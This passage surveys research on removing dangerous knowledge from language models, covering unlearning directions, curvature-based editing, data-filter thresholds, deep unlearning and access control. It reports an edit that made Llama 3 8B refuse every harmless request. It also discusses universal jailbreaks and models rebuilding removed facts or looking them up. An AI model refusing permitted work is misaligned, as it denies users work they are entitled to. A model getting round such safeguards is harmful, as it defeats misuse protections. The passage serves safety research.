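Dang and colleagues found larger gains from unlearning true knowledge, but only when they replaced RMU's random direction with one that represents a useful concept. One such concept is in-context learning, which includes inferring a task from the prompt. For example, a model may fail to infer the task from "Text: Japan, Label:", but will usually give the capital if the prompt has "Capital:" instead of "Label:". The researchers trained a probe to distinguish the model's activations on the two kinds of prompt, then used the probe's direction as the target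 for unlearning dangerous biology and hacking.

The table shows what happened to Zephyr-7B. Except in the second row, the prompts for the two word tasks did not name the task:

| Treatment | Opposites of words | Capitals of countries | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 24.6 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
| None, prompt names the task | 74.4 | 91.5 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
| Random direction | 14.6 | 11.2 | 54.9 | 25.9 |
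| Direction for opposites | 39.0 | 8.4 | 53.3 | 25.0 |
| Direction for capitals | 0.0 | 69.0 | 54.8 | 27.4 |

Unlearning with the direction for capitals raised accuracy on capitals from 24.6 to 69.0 percent. Unlearning with a random direction removed just as much dangerous knowledge but lowered accuracy on capitals, so the gain must come from the chosen direction and not from the loss of knowledge about biology or hacking. The model already had the ability before the edit, when it scored 91.5 percent if the prompt named the task. In effect, the edit built that instruction into the weights, which made the model worse at finding opposites because the instruction was wrong for that task.

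Editing Qwen2.5-7B with a direction taken from prompts that contained five worked examples raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 10.1 to 47.2 percent. However, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 71.8 to 58.7. The unedited model scored 81.8 percent on GSM8K when the worked examples were in the prompt, with no loss on MMLU.

Another experiment shows more clearly that the gain does not require unlearning. Unlearning with a direction for truthfulness raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but steering the unedited model with the same direction also raised them, without changing its weights or selectively removing any dangerous knowledge.

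These side effects can also be harmful. When the edit used a direction associated with refusal, Llama 3 8B refused every harmless request in a test set, up from 3.8 percent, although its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points. A developer who checked only MMLU and WMDP would have considered the edit successful.

### Removing memorised examples

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a network that reproduce memorised training examples. They split each weight matrix into simple components and estimated each component's curvature, which is how sharply the loss, averaged over many texts, would rise if that component changed. Components used for many texts have high curvature, while those used for only a few memorised passages have low curvature, because changing them doesn't affect the loss on most texts.

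In symbols, they write the weights of a layer as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}$$

where each $u_i v_j^{\top}$ is a component and $C_{ij}$ is its size. They estimate its curvature as $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ measures how strong the gradients are along $u_i$ and $\mu_j$ how strong the activations are along $v_j$. They keep the components with the most curvature until these account for a chosen share of the total, such as 60 percent, and set the rest to zero. The method doesn't need a list of memorised passages, although the researchers used one to choose which layers to edit.

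They first tried this on an image classifier that had trained on ImageNet with a tenth of the labels replaced at random. The table compares it with rank reduction, an older way to remove components. The first two columns of scores are for the mislabelled training images, and the last is for new images:

| Edit | Gives the memorised wrong label | Gives the true label | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
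| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Rank reduction | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Removing low-curvature components | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

This is a real improvement in the retain domain, but the loss of the wrong labels may not fully explain it. Both edits removed the same share of those labels, but accuracy on new images rose by 4.7 points after removing low-curvature components and by only 0.8 after rank reduction. Either rank reduction did more damage elsewhere, or removing low-curvature components also helps in some other way. Merullo and colleagues suspect that it acts as regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Applying the same edit to a network trained on correct labels would help to separate these explanations. Such a network scored 77.2 percent without any edit, so the edit recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the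 wrong labels.

The results were less favourable for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. The edit cut exact recitation of passages the model had memorised from 99.9 to 3.4 percent, but raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. That is a rise of 0.18 in the loss, about five times what the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts for deleting half of Chinchilla's training text. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

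| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that needs arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On some mathematics problems, the model used the same method as before but made arithmetic errors, such as adding 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It also lost rare facts more often than common ones. Accuracy at naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. Arithmetic and rare facts seem to depend on narrow components much like those that store memorised passages, so removing memorised passages also damages arithmetic and recall of rare facts.

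The gains in logical reasoning were small and occurred on only some of the tests, and a higher score need not mean better reasoning. In one published example, the task was to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The original model misread the "and" as "or" and answered "True". The edited model kept the "and" and answered "False", but it still wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. That mistake didn't change the answer because combining any value with "and False" gives false.

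### Rank reduction

Rank reduction also splits a weight matrix into components, but it ranks them by their size in the matrix instead of their effect on the loss:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The developer sorts the sizes $s_i$ and deletes the smallest components, as compression programs do to make models smaller. In 2023, Sharma, Ash and Misra reported that reducing the rank of selected layers improved reasoning in language models. Their edit removed small components of the weights and did not target any knowledge or skill. Such a gain is therefore a side effect of simplifying the weights, unless further tests link it to something the model lost.

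In a comparison by Merullo and colleagues, rank reduction cut OLMo-2 7B's exact recitation of memorised passages to 3.0 percent and raised perplexity from 19.0 to 22.5, almost as much as their own edit did. They note that rank reduction can also make a model drop small words such as "the" or write incoherently, which benchmark scores may not reveal. A reasoning test with short answers, for example, could miss this damage. They saw it in two of 20 sampled continuations and suggest that the model might need more training to write normally again.

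## Setting the cut when dangerous and useful knowledge overlap

A developer who removes a dangerous subject has to decide how much related knowledge to lose with it, and average scores are a poor guide.

### How a small average loss can hide a large one

Suppose a collection has 100 million documents, of which 100,000 are about a dangerous part of biology. A filter finds 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It therefore removes 95,000 target documents and 999,000 harmless ones, so its precision is about 9 percent. If the mistakes are spread evenly across subjects, each subject loses about 1 percent of its documents, which hardly matters. But if they all fall on the collection's 2 million harmless biology documents, the filter removes about half of those documents.

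Losing half of biology would barely change the average loss. If it raised the loss on biology text by 0.1, the loss over the whole collection would rise by only 0.002, because biology is 2 percent of the text. Two training runs on identical data can differ by more than that.

The developer could see the problem by sampling the removed documents. Out of 1,000, about 87 would be targets, and nearly all of the other 913 would be ordinary biology. But a sample of the documents the filter kept gives little information about what the filter missed, since only about one in 20,000 of them is a target. To measure recall, the developer needs a separate set of documents already known to be dangerous.

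A second filtering stage can reduce the damage. If it lowered the rate of wrong flags from 1 percent to 0.1 percent while catching the same targets, the filter would remove 99,900 harmless documents. Even if all of these were about biology, they would make up only 5 percent of the text on that subject.

### Choosing a threshold

The nearest subject that people want to keep needs its own long test. For a filter aimed at dangerous virology, that subject might be immunology. At an accuracy near 50 percent, a test needs about 2,500 questions to reduce the standard error of one score to one percentage point, and few existing exams have that many on a single field.

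One threshold isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got different trade-offs between safety and usefulness by moving the threshold of their weapons filter. Suppose a developer trains five small models with increasingly strict filters and gets these scores, where guessing scores 25 percent:

| Documents removed (invented figures) | Dangerous biology | Ordinary biology | Average of all subjects |
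|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 62 | 58.0 |
| 0.3% | 48 | 62 | 58.0 |
| 1% | 35 | 60 | 57.9 |
| 3% | 31 | 54 | 57.6 |
| 8% | 29 | 47 | 57.2 |

Compared with no filter, a 1 percent cut lowers the score on the dangerous-knowledge exam by 25 points and the score on ordinary biology by two. Raising the cut from 1 to 8 percent lowers the dangerous-knowledge score by only six more points but the biology score by another 13. Most developers would stop near 1 percent, though one worried about a catastrophe might accept the 3 percent cut. The last column doesn't help with this choice because it falls by less than a point over the whole range.

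Training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs roughly $20,000, so a large developer can afford to test several thresholds and repeat a few runs. The results may differ for a much larger model, so the developer should check the chosen threshold again at the largest size they can afford.

The developer should also say which users bear the loss. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an example, although Anthropic restricted the model's answers and left its knowledge in place. Classifiers detected requests about certain subjects and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this didn't happen in more than 95 percent of sessions. But it did happen for most requests about biology and chemistry, so biologists lost much of the new model's benefit while most other users were unaffected.

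Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch, including many that were very likely harmless, so that people in other fields could use the model sooner. In August, an update cut the number of switches on biology questions by about 85 percent, with the gains mainly in everyday health questions, teaching and clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers still couldn't use Fable 5 for their research. The 85 percent is therefore an average that includes a group with little improvement.

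### Can the knowledge be separated?

The invented scores conveniently include a stretch where dangerous knowledge falls quickly and ordinary biology hardly changes. Critics of removal doubt that real subjects have such a stretch, because dangerous and useful knowledge are often the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came from isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A programmer who writes secure code has to understand the flaws an attacker would exploit.

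Anthropic decided not to rely on filtering to prevent misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. According to a member of its safeguards staff, removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do in those fields. Broader filters gave mixed results. The company thought an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists.

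One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied that this account omits details outsiders need to judge it: figures for how much dangerous and neighbouring knowledge each filter removed, whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages, and whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, replacing removed documents with extra general biology material prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge, and scores on ordinary biology did not drop noticeably.

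Both accounts could be right. O'Brien and colleagues tested 6.9-billion-parameter models with multiple-choice questions, whereas Anthropic was concerned with what much stronger models could help someone do. A filter that removes the answers to exam questions might still leave a strong model with enough general biology to be dangerous. Filtering individual tokens may separate dangerous from useful knowledge more precisely. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that this works even with imperfect labels, but it still somewhat reduced performance in the most closely related subject.

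Supporters of filtering also argue that even a real loss of useful knowledge may matter little. They suggest that a model that knows as much biology as a first-year doctoral student might serve more than 99 percent of users well, and that the rest could apply for a different version. Nobody has published a measurement to support that figure. The number of people who need the lost knowledge also doesn't fully measure its value, because a few of them may be developing vaccines for everyone else.

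### Working out what was removed

A model may also be able to deduce a removed fact, C, from two facts it kept, A and B. The developer can prevent this by removing A or B as well, or by damaging the model's ability to reason. In principle, the developer could instead train the model to reason normally about everything except C, but critics of unlearning expect such an exception to be either easy to bypass or harmful to the rest of the model.

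*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) turns this into a definition. If $K$ is the set of facts the model knew and $U$ is the set removed, then the removal of a fact $k$ is "deep" only if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ R)$$

where $\Omega$ stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts by a set of rules $R$. If the model has lost the fact itself but could still deduce it, the paper calls the unlearning superficial. Because a developer could satisfy the definition by deleting far too much, the paper also defines a minimal version.

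*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a test of unlearning in which one target was the statement that Oxford Properties, a company, owns Brookfield Place in Toronto. After the edit, the model's entropy on this statement, a measure of its uncertainty, had risen from 0.411 to 1.205, so it appeared to have forgotten. But the model was still fairly sure of two other statements in the test data that together imply the target. These were that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.726) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (0.361).

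Another target was the fact that Bridgewater Township, New Jersey, is in Somerset County. The model still contained the facts that Bridgewater borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County. Neighbouring towns can be in different counties, so these facts don't prove that Bridgewater is in Somerset County, but they make it a good guess. A definition based on strict deduction may therefore miss some ways a model can recover a fact.

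*Evaluating Deep Unlearning* and similar work led to methods that trace backwards from the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as finding which supporting facts to remove so that the model can't rebuild the target. These facts are usually harmless and useful, so removing them usually means losing knowledge worth keeping. If there are five separate ways to deduce a target, with no facts in common, the developer has to remove at least five facts besides the target. Removing 1,000 such targets could mean removing 5,000 harmless facts as well.

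These examples need only one or two steps of reasoning, but a laboratory procedure may need many. Suppose a model has to work out ten missing steps and gets each one right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right about 11 percent of the time, or about 60 percent of the time if it gets each step right 95 percent of the time. By this rough calculation, removal makes a long procedure much harder to reconstruct than a single fact, but this protection weakens as models get better at reasoning.

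Supporters of removal also reply that a model without the knowledge has to reason its way to an answer, probably in writing that a monitoring program can read. Critics can respond that a model with a search tool can look up a missing fact instead of deducing it, so the developer needs a way to monitor or prevent that too. They argue that if the monitoring works, the developer doesn't need the filter.

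That argument is strongest for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, though a filter could still help there when monitoring fails. The argument doesn't work for open-weight models, because users can switch off the monitoring and undo the refusal training. But Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, says that filtering is insufficient on its own for open-weight models, and he expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but fail as models improve.

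The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a position between the two camps. Bengio and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to limit harmful abilities better when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behaviour. This is a problem for a developer who hopes to remove only the dangerous part of a subject, because a broader filter also removes more of the useful knowledge. The report adds that whether text is harmful depends on its context, and that researchers don't yet fully understand how training data produces a model's abilities. It judges that unlearning can make models substantially safer, but at the expense of some good uses of the same knowledge.

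### Keeping the knowledge and restricting access

Removing knowledge from a model takes it away from every user, including vaccine researchers. Roland and colleagues call the choice between releasing a dangerous ability and withholding its benefits a dual-use dilemma. They propose access control, which gives each user only the abilities their work requires. Developers can do this in several ways, some of which still use removal.

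The simplest option is to give everyone the filtered model and let approved researchers connect it to a library of the missing papers. The library could supply facts, but it would probably help less with skills that take practice, such as finding flaws in software.

A developer can also pretrain a model on filtered data, copy it, and continue training one copy on the removed text. Ordinary users get the filtered version, and registered biologists get the other. This needs only one full pretraining run, but the developer has to keep both versions running, which Roland and colleagues consider inefficient when few people use one of them. The number of possible versions also doubles with each sensitive subject that can be present or absent, so four subjects give 16 versions.

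Developers can save computing power by sharing a single filtered model and storing what each version adds in a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. In a test with 800-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues found that adapters kept the wanted subjects and left out the others about as well as separate filtered models did. They caution that an adapter may be too small to hold everything a model would learn about a subject in pretraining. Removable modules, which the developer trains along with the rest of the model, are meant to avoid this problem. Anthropic had not used them in any production model when it described the research.

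Anthropic's newest models keep all the knowledge in one set of weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a broad test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6 percent, slightly below Mythos's 75.3. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The safeguards might matter much more for protein design, but that page gives a score only for Mythos, 85.1 percent, so readers can't tell how much an ordinary Fable user loses.

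This arrangement removes nothing from the model, so it avoids the side effects of removal. It is also easier to correct. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology restrictions within about two months by retraining the classifier, whereas a developer who had filtered out too much biology would have to train the model further or start again.

Classifiers leave the dangerous knowledge in the model's weights, where someone who steals the weights or gets past the classifiers could reach it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic thought it was likely impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. To help detect attacks, Anthropic also required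 business customers to let it keep their conversations with the model for 30 days, which burdens even people who will never ask about a pathogen.

Restricted access also depends on deciding whom to trust. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper about giving cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, suggests several tiers of access based on how likely a request is to serve an attack and how much damage the attack could do. Its proposals would need support from the companies that run models on behalf of others. A large drug company will probably find it easier to prove its good intentions than a student or a small laboratory in a poor country, so some of the people who lose out under removal may also lose out under restricted access.

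The paper also suggests using unlearning to build tools that can do only defensive work, so a developer can combine removal with restricted access. For open-weight models, some such combination is the only way to limit access. For example, Moonshot AI has two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it could publish the weights of the filtered version and offer the full version only through its own servers.
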